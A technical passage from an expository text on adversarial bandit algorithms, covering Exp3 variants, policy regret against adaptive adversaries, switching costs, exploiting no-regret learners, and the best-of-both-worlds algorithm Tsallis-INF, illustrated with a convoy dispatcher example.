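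The bound can still hold because regret can be negative. In a luckier run, B's estimated total might be only 20,000 halfway through. The dispatcher then switches to B after about 20,000 days of heavy losses and finishes with a total loss about 130,000 lower than that of the best fixed road. If those were the only two outcomes, as many as 27% of runs could end with a regret of 350,000 without violating the bound on average regret. For some choices of B's loss in the first half, the probability of regret proportional to T stays above a fixed positive number no matter how long the game is.

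Other algorithms besides Exp3 have this problem. Pogodin and Lattimore (2019) prove in *On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* that, for a large class of algorithms with standard importance weighting, the variance of the regret is of order T², the largest possible order when losses are bounded. They "suspect the severity of the situation is not widely appreciated".

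### Exp3.P and Exp3-IX

Choosing a road uniformly at random in a small fraction of rounds keeps the probabilities from getting too close to zero, but Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain why this isn't enough. To keep regret at order $\sqrt{T}$, the fraction can't exceed about $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the variance of a road's estimated total can then still be of order $T^{3/2}$. In a million rounds, the typical error can therefore be about 32,000.

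Exp3.P explores at random and also deliberately biases its estimates upward, adding $\beta/p_{t,i}$ to every arm's estimated reward in each round, where β is a small constant. The bonus is largest for the arms it is least likely to play. With high probability, an arm's estimated total is then not far below its true total, so the learner is unlikely to abandon a good arm because of one bad draw. The bonus is similar to UCB1's optimism, but it doesn't require rewards to come from a fixed distribution.

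The random exploration wastes many rounds when many arms are bad. With the settings Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give for a million rounds, Exp3.P chooses uniformly at random in about 0.5% of rounds with ten arms, and in almost 9% with 1,000 arms.

Neu showed that a high-probability guarantee doesn't need this exploration. His algorithm, Exp3-IX, changes only the denominator of the estimate:

$$\tilde{\ell}_{t,i} = \frac{\ell_{t,i}}{p_{t,i} + \gamma} \quad \text{if the learner played arm } i, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

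No estimate can exceed 1/γ. In the two-road example, Neu's setting for γ is about 0.0004, so the dispatcher records the unlucky loss of 0.3 as about 720 instead of 600,000. The estimate is too low on average. The error is negligible for arms the learner plays often, but it reaches half the true loss when an arm's probability equals γ. Arms with low probabilities therefore look better than they are, and the learner tries them more often. Neu calls this *implicit exploration*, which is what IX stands for.

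With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of Exp3-IX is at most

$$2\sqrt{2KT\ln K} + \left(\sqrt{\frac{2KT}{\ln K}} + 1\right)\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

The settings don't depend on δ, so one run of the algorithm has this guarantee at every confidence level. Exp3.P has a similar bound. For ten arms and a million rounds, they give:

| Probability of exceeding the bound | Exp3.P | Exp3-IX |
|---|---|---|
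| At most 10% | 29,500 | 22,400 |
| At most 1% | 34,300 | 29,200 |
| At most one in a million | 53,500 | 56,300 |

Exp3-IX's regret bound, which holds with probability at least 99%, is more than four times Exp3's bound on expected regret, but is still only 0.03 per round.

Neu also adapts Exp3-IX to a harder benchmark, the best schedule that changes arms at most S times. After each round, the learner redistributes a small part of the total weight equally among all arms, so an arm that has long done badly can recover quickly. The leading term of the regret bound is $2\sqrt{2KTS\ln(KT/(\delta S))}$. With ten arms, ten changes, a million rounds and $\delta = 0.01$, this is about 121,000, or 0.12 per round. A dispatcher who tracks seasonal changes therefore needs a much longer horizon to get the same per-round guarantee as one who compares herself with a single road.

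High-probability bounds are also useful against an adaptive adversary. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* notes that Exp3.P's regret bound holds against such an adversary. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi average this bound over all confidence levels to obtain a bound on expected regret. For ten arms and a million rounds, the resulting bound is about 26,800. Audibert and Bubeck conjectured in 2010 that no algorithm can remove the logarithm from expected regret against an adaptive adversary. All these bounds apply to ordinary regret, not policy regret.

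## Adversaries that react to past choices

Suppose the ambusher has one informer, who works at a checkpoint on road A. If the season's first convoy takes road A, the informer copies the dispatcher's codebook, and the ambusher destroys every later convoy, whichever road it takes. If the first convoy takes any other road, the ambusher never gets the codebook and every convoy arrives.

On each day after the first, all ten roads have the same loss. No other road would have saved that day's convoy, so the dispatcher's ordinary regret is zero even if she loses 999,999 convoys out of a million.

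Arora and colleagues trace the problem to the benchmark. With $f_t$ again giving the loss in round t as a function of all the choices so far, ordinary regret compares the learner's loss with $f_t(I_1,\dots,I_{t-1},y)$, the loss of arm y after the adversary has reacted to the arms the learner really played. Policy regret uses the loss of playing y from the start:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(I_1,\dots,I_t)\right] - \min_{y} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

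In the codebook example, the second term is zero because any road except A keeps the codebook safe. A dispatcher who starts on road A with probability p therefore has policy regret p(T − 1). The ambusher can post his informer on the road she is most likely to take first, and with ten roads she takes that one with probability at least 0.1. Over a million rounds, her policy regret is at least about 100,000, whatever algorithm she uses. Arora and colleagues use this argument to prove that no bandit algorithm has sublinear policy regret against an adaptive adversary with unlimited memory. Scouts on every road wouldn't help, because she has to choose the first road before they report.

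An adversary can also defeat Exp3 without relying on the first move. It repeats Exp3's calculations and sets each arm's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 will play that arm. Exp3's expected loss in each round is then the sum of the squared probabilities, which is at least 1/K, so with ten arms its expected loss over a million rounds is at least 100,000. Had the learner stayed on one arm, the adversary's copy of Exp3 would have kept lowering that arm's probability, and the total loss would have been roughly 150. Exp3's bound of about 6,800 on ordinary pseudo-regret still holds. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, warn that published $\sqrt{T}$ bounds against "adaptive" adversaries are easy to misunderstand because they use ordinary regret.

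### When low regret makes things worse

Suppose the dispatcher shares a weak bridge with a rival haulier. Each day, each of them either keeps to the load limit or overloads. Her losses are:

| | Rival keeps to the limit | Rival overloads |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps to the limit | 0.25 | 1 |
| She overloads | 0 | 0.75 |

The rival keeps to the limit on the first day, then each day copies what she did the day before. She loses 0.25 a day if she always keeps to the limit, and 0.75 a day after the first day if she always overloads.

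On any day, overloading is better for her by 0.25 whatever the rival does, so a learner with low ordinary regret must overload almost every day. Exp3's regret bound for two arms and a million rounds is 1,665, so on average it can keep to the limit on at most about 6,700 days. It therefore loses at least 740,000, compared with 250,000 for constant restraint. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. In this game it doesn't, because constant restraint has a policy regret of zero and an ordinary regret of 250,000.

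### Playing in blocks

The dispatcher can exploit the fact that the rival remembers only one day. An adversary has *memory m* if the loss in each round depends only on the current arm and the m arms before it. An oblivious adversary has memory 0, and an ambusher who keeps a week of convoy records has memory 7.

Arora and colleagues wrap an ordinary bandit algorithm in a simple loop:

1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m.
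2. At the start of each block, get an arm from the algorithm and play it throughout the block.
3. At the end of the block, give the algorithm the block's average loss as if it were the loss of a single round.

After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary's memory covers only rounds in which the learner played the block's arm, so the loss is the same as if the learner had always played that arm. In the bridge example, with blocks of 44 days, overloading after a block of restraint gives a loss of 0 on the first day and 0.75 on each later day, an average of 0.73. Restraint after a block of overloading gives a loss of 1 on the first day and 0.25 on each later day, an average of 0.27, so the algorithm can now identify restraint as the better choice.

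If the algorithm's ordinary regret after J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret is at most

$$\tau R\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

The algorithm makes only T/τ decisions, but each one counts τ times, which gives the first term. The second term allows a loss of 1 for each of the first m rounds of every block, and the third covers an incomplete block at the end. For an algorithm with regret $C\sqrt{J}$, the first term is $C\sqrt{T\tau}$, which grows with τ while the second shrinks. These two terms balance when τ is of order $T^{1/3}$, which makes both of order $T^{2/3}$.

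If the learner knows m, it can leave the first m rounds of each block out of the average. The algorithm inside the loop then faces an oblivious adversary, so the earlier bound for Exp3 applies. For ten arms, a million rounds and a memory of 1, the best block length is about 44 and the bound on policy regret is about 67,800, ten times Exp3's bound on ordinary regret. With a memory of 10, the best block length is about 206 and the bound rises to 146,000. A learner that doesn't know m can still use blocks, but its bound grows in proportion to m + 1 instead of $m^{1/3}$.

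### Paying to switch

Suppose the ambusher fixes all the losses in advance, but the dispatcher loses one extra convoy each time she changes road, because she has to move the depot. This is an adversary with memory 1, since her loss each day also depends on the previous day's road.

With full information, algorithms that seldom change their choice keep the total regret over $T$ rounds, including switching costs, at order $\sqrt{T}$. With bandit feedback, repeating each choice for a block of rounds gives order $T^{2/3}$, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. For a million rounds with constants set to 1, the regret is 1,000 with full information and 10,000 with bandit feedback.

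Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues explain the difference with two arms. The first arm's loss follows a random walk, moving each round by an independent random amount of typical size 1. The second arm's loss is either always higher or always lower than the first's by $T^{-1/3}$, which is 0.01 for a million rounds. A learner that stays on one arm observes a random walk that looks the same whichever arm is better. When it switches, the change it observes is the gap plus one random step. Detecting a gap of 0.01 in noise of size 1 takes about 10,000 such comparisons, and each requires a switch. A learner that switches much less often can't find the better arm, so it incurs an extra loss of 0.01 in about half of the rounds, or 5,000 in total. With full information, a single round would reveal which arm is better.

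This random walk soon leaves the range from 0 to 1. In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) replace it with a walk in which each round's value is that of an earlier "parent" round plus fresh noise. The parent's number is the round's number in binary with the last 1 changed to 0. For example, the parent of round 180 is round 176, whose parent is round 160. In a million rounds, each value contains at most 20 noise terms, so the losses stay in range with high probability. The learner gains information about the gap only when it plays different arms in a round and its parent, and each switch falls between at most 20 rounds and their parents.

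The resulting lower bound is $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}/(100 \log_2 T)$. For ten arms and a million rounds this is about 11, far below the bound of 640 that applies even without switching costs, and it overtakes that bound only at around $10^{20}$ rounds. The theorem therefore establishes how fast regret must grow, but the figure of 10,000 is not a proven minimum.

Gan (2026) shows in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* that the exact order for long horizons is $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}/(\ln(T/K))^{2/3}$, so plain blocks are slightly worse than optimal. Because the learner gets its information from switches, Gan's algorithm switches up to four times at random moments within a block and gives more weight to losses observed close to a switch. For ten arms and a million rounds, the logarithmic factor is about 5, but the theorem doesn't specify its constants.

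An algorithm that ignores switching costs can do very badly. Dekel and colleagues prove that an adversary can force any algorithm with ordinary regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ to switch actions on the order of $T$ times, up to logarithmic factors. Exp3 is such an algorithm, so without blocks it can have almost linear policy regret against an adversary with memory 1.

These lower bounds depend on losses being related across rounds. If each arm's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues get regret of order $\sqrt{T \log\log\log T}$ with only about $\log\log T$ switches, whatever the gaps between the arms' mean losses. Switching therefore adds almost nothing to the regret of a dispatcher whose losses vary only with the weather in this way.

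Full information helps less against an adversary that reacts in more complicated ways. Scouts can report the loss each other road would have caused today, given the convoys already sent, but not the loss it would have caused if the dispatcher had always used it. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that an adversary with a memory of 2 can force policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$ even with full information, if the losses are allowed to drift outside the range from 0 to 1.

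The table shows the best achievable growth rate of policy regret, up to logarithmic factors, and the resulting regret after a million rounds with constants set to 1.

| Adversary | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sqrt{T}$ (1,000) | $\sqrt{T}$ (1,000) |
| Oblivious, with switching costs | $\sqrt{T}$ (1,000) | $T^{2/3}$ (10,000) |
| Fixed memory of 2 or more | $T^{2/3}$ (10,000) | $T^{2/3}$ (10,000) |
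| Unlimited memory | T (1 million) | T (1 million) |

### Opponents with interests of their own

In a repeated game, the opponent also has payoffs. A player with low regret does nearly as well as the best fixed action against the opponent's actual play. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, this guarantees her an average payoff of at least the minimax value, minus an amount that shrinks to zero over time. If all players in any game have low regret, the empirical distribution of their joint play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a distribution over combinations of actions from which no player would gain by committing to a single action. The actions may still cycle forever, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* illustrates with rock-paper-scissors.

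An opponent who knows that the player is using a learning algorithm can plan against it. The usual benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most the opponent could earn per round by announcing a fixed mix of actions and letting the player choose her best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, show that under mild assumptions an opponent can get almost this much from any learner with low regret by playing a slightly adjusted version of that mix in every round. Against two learners, the opponent may be unable to get this much, according to *Playing against no-regret players* (2022).

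In some games the opponent can get much more. In this version of an example from Deng and colleagues, each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The opponent can profit only if it plays Bottom with probability above 1/2 and the learner plays Right, but the learner prefers Middle against such a mix.

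Now suppose the opponent plays Top for 500,000 rounds and then Bottom for 500,000, while the learner always chooses the action with the highest total so far. Halfway through, the totals are 50,000 for Left, −500,000 for Middle and 0 for Right. Left loses its lead after another 50,000 rounds, and the learner switches to Right. Middle now earns 1 per round, but it needs the whole second half to make up its earlier losses. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450,000 rounds, and the opponent earns 900,000.

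Hedge behaves almost identically, because it rarely plays an action whose total is far behind. Exp3 belongs to the same class of *mean-based* learners, and Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can exploit them. The learner's total is about zero, and no fixed action would have done better, so its regret is also about zero.

But Middle would have earned 1 in each of the 450,000 rounds in which the learner played Right. *Swap regret* captures this failure by measuring how much more the learner would have earned if it had replaced each action, every time it was played, with the best single substitute for that action. In this example, swap regret is 450,000.

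Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner has sublinear swap regret, an opponent can earn at most a vanishing amount more than the Stackelberg value per round. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, the action in each group must be nearly a best response to the opponent's average mix in that group, or the swap regret would be large. The opponent therefore averages little more than the Stackelberg value in each group.

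Over a finite horizon, an opponent can still earn much more than the Stackelberg value against a learner with low swap regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* gives a game in which the learner gains at most ε per round by avoiding an action that benefits the opponent. If the learner's swap regret is r per round, the opponent can earn r/ε per round above the Stackelberg value. With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.001, the excess is 0.1.

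Low ordinary regret is enough if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions. An ambusher whose only aim is to destroy convoys therefore can't exploit Hedge in this way. However, according to the same review, a seller can extract a buyer's full surplus if the buyer uses a mean-based algorithm.

An opponent that reacts to a learner's past choices can still exploit it even if the learner has low regret on every interval of play. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) describes a game with three actions per player in which gradient ascent has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ on every interval. The opponent earns 1/2 per round, more than the Stackelberg value of 1/3, by changing its action whenever the learner settles on one.

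The main result of Fikioris and colleagues concerns players with budgets, such as automated bidders in advertising auctions. No learner with a budget can guarantee low regret on every sequence, because it must decide whether to spend or save before seeing later opportunities. But they construct a learner that limits the opponent's total payoff to within order $\sqrt{T}$ of a Stackelberg benchmark adapted to budgets. It also has low regret when the opponent plays a fixed mixed strategy.

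Computational difficulty offers the learner some protection. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can find a nearly optimal plan against a deterministic mean-based learner in every game. A nearly optimal plan is one that comes within a small constant per round of the best plan. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) considers an opponent who doesn't know the learner's payoffs, and cites a result that even approximating the Stackelberg strategy then takes exponential time. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out simple plans that work against particular learners, such as the two-step plan in the example.

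### When actions change the state

A *Markov decision process* uses a state to represent lasting effects, such as the condition of the dispatcher's trucks. In each round, the learner sees the state, chooses an action, incurs a loss and moves to a new state. The *transition function* gives the probability of each new state for every current state and action. The benchmark is the best fixed *policy*, a rule that assigns each state an action or a probability distribution over actions.

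*Online learning with dynamics* (2020) sets out a version in which the learner knows the fixed transition function and the adversary chooses a loss for every state and action in each round. The theory also assumes that a fixed policy's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on the starting state. This excludes the codebook example, where no action can undo the theft. Arora and colleagues say that their limit on memory serves the same purpose as an earlier assumption that the environment allows rapid recovery from mistakes. Irreversible harm, a central concern with AI systems, violates both conditions.

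Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023) report in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* that, if the transition function is fixed, existing algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ however the adversary chooses the losses. Such results typically apply to play divided into episodes that restart from the same state. Dekel and colleagues show that in one uninterrupted run with bandit feedback, regret of order $T^{2/3}$ can be unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors. They derive this from bandit problems with switching costs, which are Markov decision processes whose state is the previous arm.

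An adversary that also controls the transitions is much harder to learn against. Suppose each trip passes 20 junctions, the convoy can turn left or right at each, and only one sequence of turns reaches the destination. After every turn the convoy sees a red or a green signpost. If green always meant "on course", the dispatcher could learn the route one junction at a time. But if a saboteur reassigns the colours at random every day, she can't learn anything from the signposts, only whether the whole trip succeeded. There are about 1.05 million possible sequences, so she can't try them all in a million days, and each extra junction doubles the number.

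Jin and colleagues cite earlier results that adversarial transitions make no-regret learning impossible in general. Their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T} + C$, up to logarithmic factors, where C measures how adversarial the transitions are and can be as large as order T. Over a million rounds, with constants set to 1, a C of 1,000 doubles the regret compared with C = 0, and a C of 100,000 multiplies it by about 100.

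*Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) instead restricts the adversary to transitions random enough that the influence of past states fades. Under this *mixing* assumption, a learner that sees the transition function and the losses after each round has a regret bound, even though the adversary chooses new transitions every round. A 2004 hardness result applies to deterministic transitions, which need not mix.

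## One algorithm for both environments and what the protection costs

When rewards come from a fixed distribution, an algorithm built for the worst case keeps testing inferior arms even after the best arm is clear. In a game of 100 million rounds, for example, Exp3.P picks an arm uniformly at random in about 0.05% of them. Each random pick in the running example adds 0.09 to the pseudo-regret on average, so this exploration alone contributes about 4,500, compared with 829 for the Lai–Robbins term over the whole game.

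Exp3 without random picks can waste even more, because a learning rate tuned to the worst case is too low for an easy problem. The proof by total weight also works in the other direction. In any round, the logarithm of the total weight falls by at most η times the learner's loss, which gives

$$\bar{R}_T \ge \frac{\ln K - \mathbb{E}[\ln(1/p^*)]}{\eta}$$

where $p^*$ is the best arm's probability at the end. If Exp3 finishes nearly certain of the best arm, its pseudo-regret is therefore at least about ln K/η, or half its upper bound. For ten arms and a million rounds that is about 3,400, and a larger gap doesn't reduce it.

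A learning rate that starts high and falls over time can avoid this loss. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, write that Exp3's regret grows at least like $\sqrt{T}$ even on a fixed distribution, but add in a footnote that this is clear only for the version with random picks.

The experiments of Zimmert and Seldin suggest that an algorithm can have an adversarial guarantee and lose little performance in practice. In their fixed environments, the best arm had a mean loss of (1 − Δ)/2 and all the others (1 + Δ)/2. Over 10 million rounds, Tsallis-INF, which has an adversarial guarantee unlike Thompson sampling and UCB1, did slightly worse than Thompson sampling and much better than the other algorithms, including UCB1 and Exp3, which performed about equally. Tsallis-INF could compare less well when losses are rare, since some stochastic algorithms can exploit the smaller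 variance.

### Monitoring and switching

One way to get both guarantees is to assume that chance produces the losses and to watch for signs that it doesn't. Bubeck and Slivkins introduced this approach with an algorithm called SAO, for "Stochastic and Adversarial Optimal". A simplified version for two roads works like this:

1. The dispatcher chooses each road with probability 1/2 until their estimated average losses differ by at least $288 \ln T/\sqrt{t}$.
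2. If that took τ rounds, she then uses the worse road with probability τ/(2t) in each later round t, and the better road otherwise.
3. After every round, she checks that the better road still leads by about as much as before, and that two different averages of each road's losses agree.
4. If a check fails, she runs Exp3.P for the rest of the game.

The two averages in step 3 are the plain average of the losses the learner saw and the importance-weighted estimate of the arm's average loss over all rounds. When the losses come from a fixed distribution, both estimate the same mean. They differ against the adversary that defeats UCB1, because every loss the learner sees is 1 while the arm's true average is 0.1.

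The checks must be strict enough that an adversary who passes them can't do much harm, yet loose enough that they rarely fail by chance, even though the dispatcher seldom uses the worse road. Bubeck and Slivkins call it "surprising and unexpected" that both are possible. In step 2, the dispatcher uses the worse road about (τ/2) ln(T/τ) times. Since τ is of order $\ln^2 T/\Delta^2$, the regret on a fixed distribution is of order $\ln^3 T/\Delta$.

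The constants make this version useless at ordinary horizons. In a million rounds, the threshold in step 1 never falls below about 4, and the two estimates can't differ by more than 2, so the dispatcher keeps choosing at random for the whole game. With a gap of 0.1, she would leave step 1 only if the horizon were at least about 4 billion rounds. Bubeck and Slivkins didn't try to tune the constants, and they describe their solution as "no more (and no less) than a theoretical proof of concept". For K arms, their full algorithm has a regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT}\,\ln^{3/2} T \ln K$ against an adversary. With ten arms and a million rounds, the logarithms multiply $\sqrt{KT}$ by about 118.

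Peter Auer and Chao-Kai Chiang refined the method in 2016. According to Zimmert and Seldin, Auer and Chiang's algorithm has the optimal order of regret on a fixed distribution and an extra logarithmic factor in its regret against an adversary, but it must be given the number of rounds in advance.

The switch is also irreversible. If a saboteur destroys enough convoys in the first month to make a check fail and then leaves, the dispatcher keeps running an adversarial algorithm for years, even though weather is the only remaining danger.

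### Modifying an adversarial algorithm

The alternative is to start with an algorithm that is already safe against an adversary and reduce its regret on a fixed distribution. Yevgeny Seldin and Aleksandrs Slivkins did this in 2014 with Exp3++, which estimates the gaps during play and adds just enough exploration to Exp3 to support those estimates. Its regret on a fixed distribution grew like $\ln^3 T$, and in 2017 Seldin and Gábor Lugosi reduced this to $\ln^2 T$.

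Gaps are hard to estimate from importance-weighted losses. To get logarithmic regret, the learner should play an arm with gap Δ with probability about $1/(\Delta^2 t)$ in round t. But the variance of the arm's estimated total loss is then of order $\Delta^2 t^2$, so the typical error is of the same order as the lead the learner is trying to measure, Δt. In the running example, the best arm's true lead after a million rounds is 100,000, and the standard deviation of an inferior arm's estimate is roughly 50,000. Exp3++ controls this error by exploring more than the ideal amount, which causes the extra logarithms.

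### Tsallis-INF

Tsallis-INF doesn't estimate gaps, test for an adversary or add exploration. With $\hat{L}_i$ as the estimated total loss of arm i, it chooses the probabilities for round t by solving

$$p_t = \arg\min_p \left( \sum_i p_i \hat{L}_i - \frac{4}{\eta_t} \sum_i \sqrt{p_i} \right)$$

The first sum alone would put all the probability on the arm with the lowest estimate. The sum of square roots is 1 for that choice and $\sqrt{K}$ for a uniform one, so subtracting it spreads the probability out. The solution is INF's formula with the learning rate scaled differently:

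$$p_{t,i} = \frac{4}{\eta_t^2(\hat{L}_i - x)^2}$$

Newton's method finds the normalising number x in a few steps. The learner then draws an arm, observes its loss and adds the new estimates to the totals.

The learning rate is $\eta_t = 2/\sqrt{t}$ with ordinary importance weighting and $\eta_t = 4/\sqrt{t}$ with the less noisy estimates that subtract 1/2 from the observed loss. The learner uses the less noisy estimates only for arms whose probability is at least $\eta_t^2$. Neither rate depends on the horizon or the gaps.

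Suppose the dispatcher starts with three roads and loses a convoy on B on day 1. With ordinary weighting, the estimated loss is 3 for B and 0 for A and C. On day 2 the learning rate is about 1.41 and x is about −2.08, so she chooses A and C with probability 0.46 each and B with probability 0.08.

The square root gives the right amount of exploration without knowing the gaps. On a fixed distribution, the best arm's estimated lead over arm i is Δt on average. Substituting this into the formula with $\eta_t = 2/\sqrt{t}$ gives a probability of about $1/(\Delta^2 t)$ of playing arm i, which is the ideal rate. This calculation ignores noise, and noise raises the average probability.

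Zimmert and Seldin also consider the sum of $p_i^\alpha$ for other powers α. This family is based on the *Tsallis entropy* and includes Exp3 as the limit when α approaches 1. To explore at the ideal rate, an algorithm with any α other than 1/2 would need a learning rate that depends on each arm's unknown gap.

### How a square root becomes a logarithm

The proof begins with a regret bound that holds for every sequence of losses. In the form given by Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, it is

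$$\bar{R}_T \le \frac{5}{4} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i \ne i^*} \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_{t,i}]}{t}} + D$$

Here i* is the best arm, and D is about 14K ln T. The square roots of the K − 1 probabilities add up to at most $\sqrt{K-1}$, and the sum of $1/\sqrt{t}$ is at most $2\sqrt{T}$. The bound is therefore at most $\frac{5}{2}\sqrt{(K-1)T} + D$ against any adversary.

Regret can come close to this only if the inferior arms keep a substantial share of the probability throughout the game. With fixed gaps, regret would then grow in proportion to T, which the bound rules out, so the inferior arms' share must shrink.

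To turn this into a calculation, write the regret as twice itself minus itself. The bound above limits the first part. With fixed gaps, the second part is exactly the sum of $\Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[p_{t,i}]$ over rounds and inferior arms. With $p$ for $\mathbb{E}[p_{t,i}]$,

$$\bar{R}_T \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i \ne i^*} \left( \frac{5}{2}\sqrt{\frac{p}{t}} - \Delta_i\, p \right) + 2D$$

For small p the square root dominates, and for large p the linear term does. The expression in brackets is largest at $p = 25/(16\Delta_i^2 t)$, where it equals $25/(16\Delta_i t)$. Since the sum of 1/t is at most ln T + 1,

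$$\bar{R}_T \le \frac{25}{16} \sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{\ln T + 1}{\Delta_i} + 2D$$

Zimmert and Seldin call this the *self-bounding* property of regret. Their own version is more careful and replaces 25/16 with 1.

The first inequality has to leave out the best arm. The algorithm plays that arm with probability close to 1, so including it would add a term of order $\sqrt{T}$ that no gap could offset. Zimmert and Seldin's analysis can leave out only one arm, so their theorem assumes a unique best arm. In their simulations, adding more copies of the best arm reduced the regret, and Shinji Ito proved in 2021 that logarithmic regret doesn't require a unique best arm.

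The argument requires the gaps between mean losses to be fixed, but not the means themselves, so Tsallis-INF withstood the alternating loss levels that misled UCB1. The same situation arises when a learner compares two options at a time and sees only which one wins. Two copies of Tsallis-INF can each choose one of the options to compare. As one copy changes its choices, the other's chances of winning rise or fall, but the gaps between its options stay the same. Both copies therefore have logarithmic regret if the quality of the options is fixed.

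Kato and Ito's *LC-Tsallis-INF* extends the algorithm to learners who see some information about the round, such as a weather forecast, before they choose. The best action may lead by a large margin on some days and a tiny one on others. Regret is logarithmic if the margin never falls below a fixed positive number. If small margins are possible but rare, regret grows at a rate between logarithmic and $\sqrt{T}$.

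### How close the bounds come to the limits

With the less noisy estimates, the leading term of Zimmert and Seldin's bound on a fixed distribution is ln T/Δ for each inferior arm. When means are near 1/2, the Lai–Robbins bound is half that, so they describe the algorithm as optimal within a factor of 2. The factor is 2 only in the limit of small gaps, because the full bound also contains 28K ln T. In the running example, the coefficient of ln T is 90 + 280 = 370, about eight times the Lai–Robbins coefficient of 45. With gaps of 0.01, the ratio falls to 2.6.

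Against an adversary, the leading term of Zimmert and Seldin's regret bound is $2\sqrt{KT}$, less than 15 times the lower bound they cite. For ten arms and a million rounds, it is about ten times the lower bound of 640 derived earlier. They attribute a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ in their bound to not knowing the number of rounds in advance.

For the running example, the proved bounds are:

| Rounds | Tsallis-INF, fixed distribution | UCB1, fixed distribution | Tsallis-INF, any losses | Exp3 with unknown horizon, any losses |
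|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,723 | 6,635 | 1,938 | 960 |
| 1 million | 5,427 | 9,951 | 8,275 | 9,597 |
| 100 million | 7,131 | 13,267 | 65,840 | 95,970 |

(The adversarial theorem as printed has 10K ln T where the proof gives 14K ln T. The table uses 14.)

At a million rounds and above, Tsallis-INF has smaller proved bounds than either specialist. The UCB1 column uses the algorithm's original analysis. A later analysis with a leading coefficient of 2/Δ would give UCB1 a bound of 180 ln T, less than half of Tsallis-INF's 370 ln T. At 10,000 rounds, most of the figures exceed 1,000, the largest pseudo-regret possible with these gaps.

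### A saboteur with a limited budget

A dispatcher may face weather on most days and a saboteur on a few. The *corruption* C measures how much the saboteur interferes. It is the largest change he makes to any road's loss each day, summed over the game. A saboteur who can destroy convoys on 20 days has C of at most 20.

The self-bounding proof needs only a small change. Corruption can reduce the regret implied by the gaps by at most 2C. Instead of subtracting the whole regret, the proof subtracts a fraction λ of it, which gives a bound of roughly

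$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i} + 2\lambda C$$

If C is small, λ = 1 is best and the saboteur adds at most 2C. If C is large, a smaller λ makes the bound grow only like $\sqrt{C}$. For the running example over a million rounds, Zimmert and Seldin's bounds are:

| Total corruption C | Regret bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,427 |
| 20 | 5,467 |
| 500 | 6,427 |
| 1,000 | 7,395 |
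| About 1,570 or more | 8,275 |

Beyond about 1,570, the bound for arbitrary losses is the smaller one. The learner never needs to know C.

To hide a gap of Δ, the saboteur uses Δ of his budget per round, so the budget lasts for C/Δ rounds. During those rounds he is a full adversary and can force regret of order $\sqrt{KC/\Delta}$, which is why the regret grows like $\sqrt{C}$. With C = 1,000 in the running example, he can hide the best road for 10,000 days and cause regret of about 316, with constants set to 1.

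Masoudian and Seldin show that the logarithmic factor in the upper bound shrinks as C grows. When C reaches 100,000, which is enough to cancel a gap of 0.1 in every one of the million rounds, the factor no longer matters and the bound has the same order as the ordinary adversarial one.

Earlier algorithms tolerated much less corruption. Masoudian and Seldin list a 2018 bound by Thodoris Lykouris and colleagues, who introduced the problem, and a 2019 improvement by Anupam Gupta and colleagues. For C = 1,000 in the running example, with constants set to 1, the 2018 bound exceeds 100,000, the maximum possible pseudo-regret. The 2019 bound is about 33,000, and the Tsallis-INF bound is about 2,400.

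These Tsallis-INF figures all measure regret in the losses after the saboteur's changes. If he falsifies only the reported losses, regret in the true losses can be up to 2C larger. The figures also assume that he acts before the learner draws the day's arm, unlike the attackers who change a report after seeing which arm the learner played.

One advantage of Exp3++ is that its regret stays polylogarithmic (a power of ln T) even when the number of corrupted losses grows in proportion to T. In Seldin and Slivkins's analysis, the adversary may have altered up to tΔ/4 of an arm's losses by any round t, which is 2.5% of them when the gap Δ is 0.1. This can halve a gap but not remove it. Zimmert and Seldin claimed a similar result for Tsallis-INF but withdrew the proof as incorrect, and they list the question as open.

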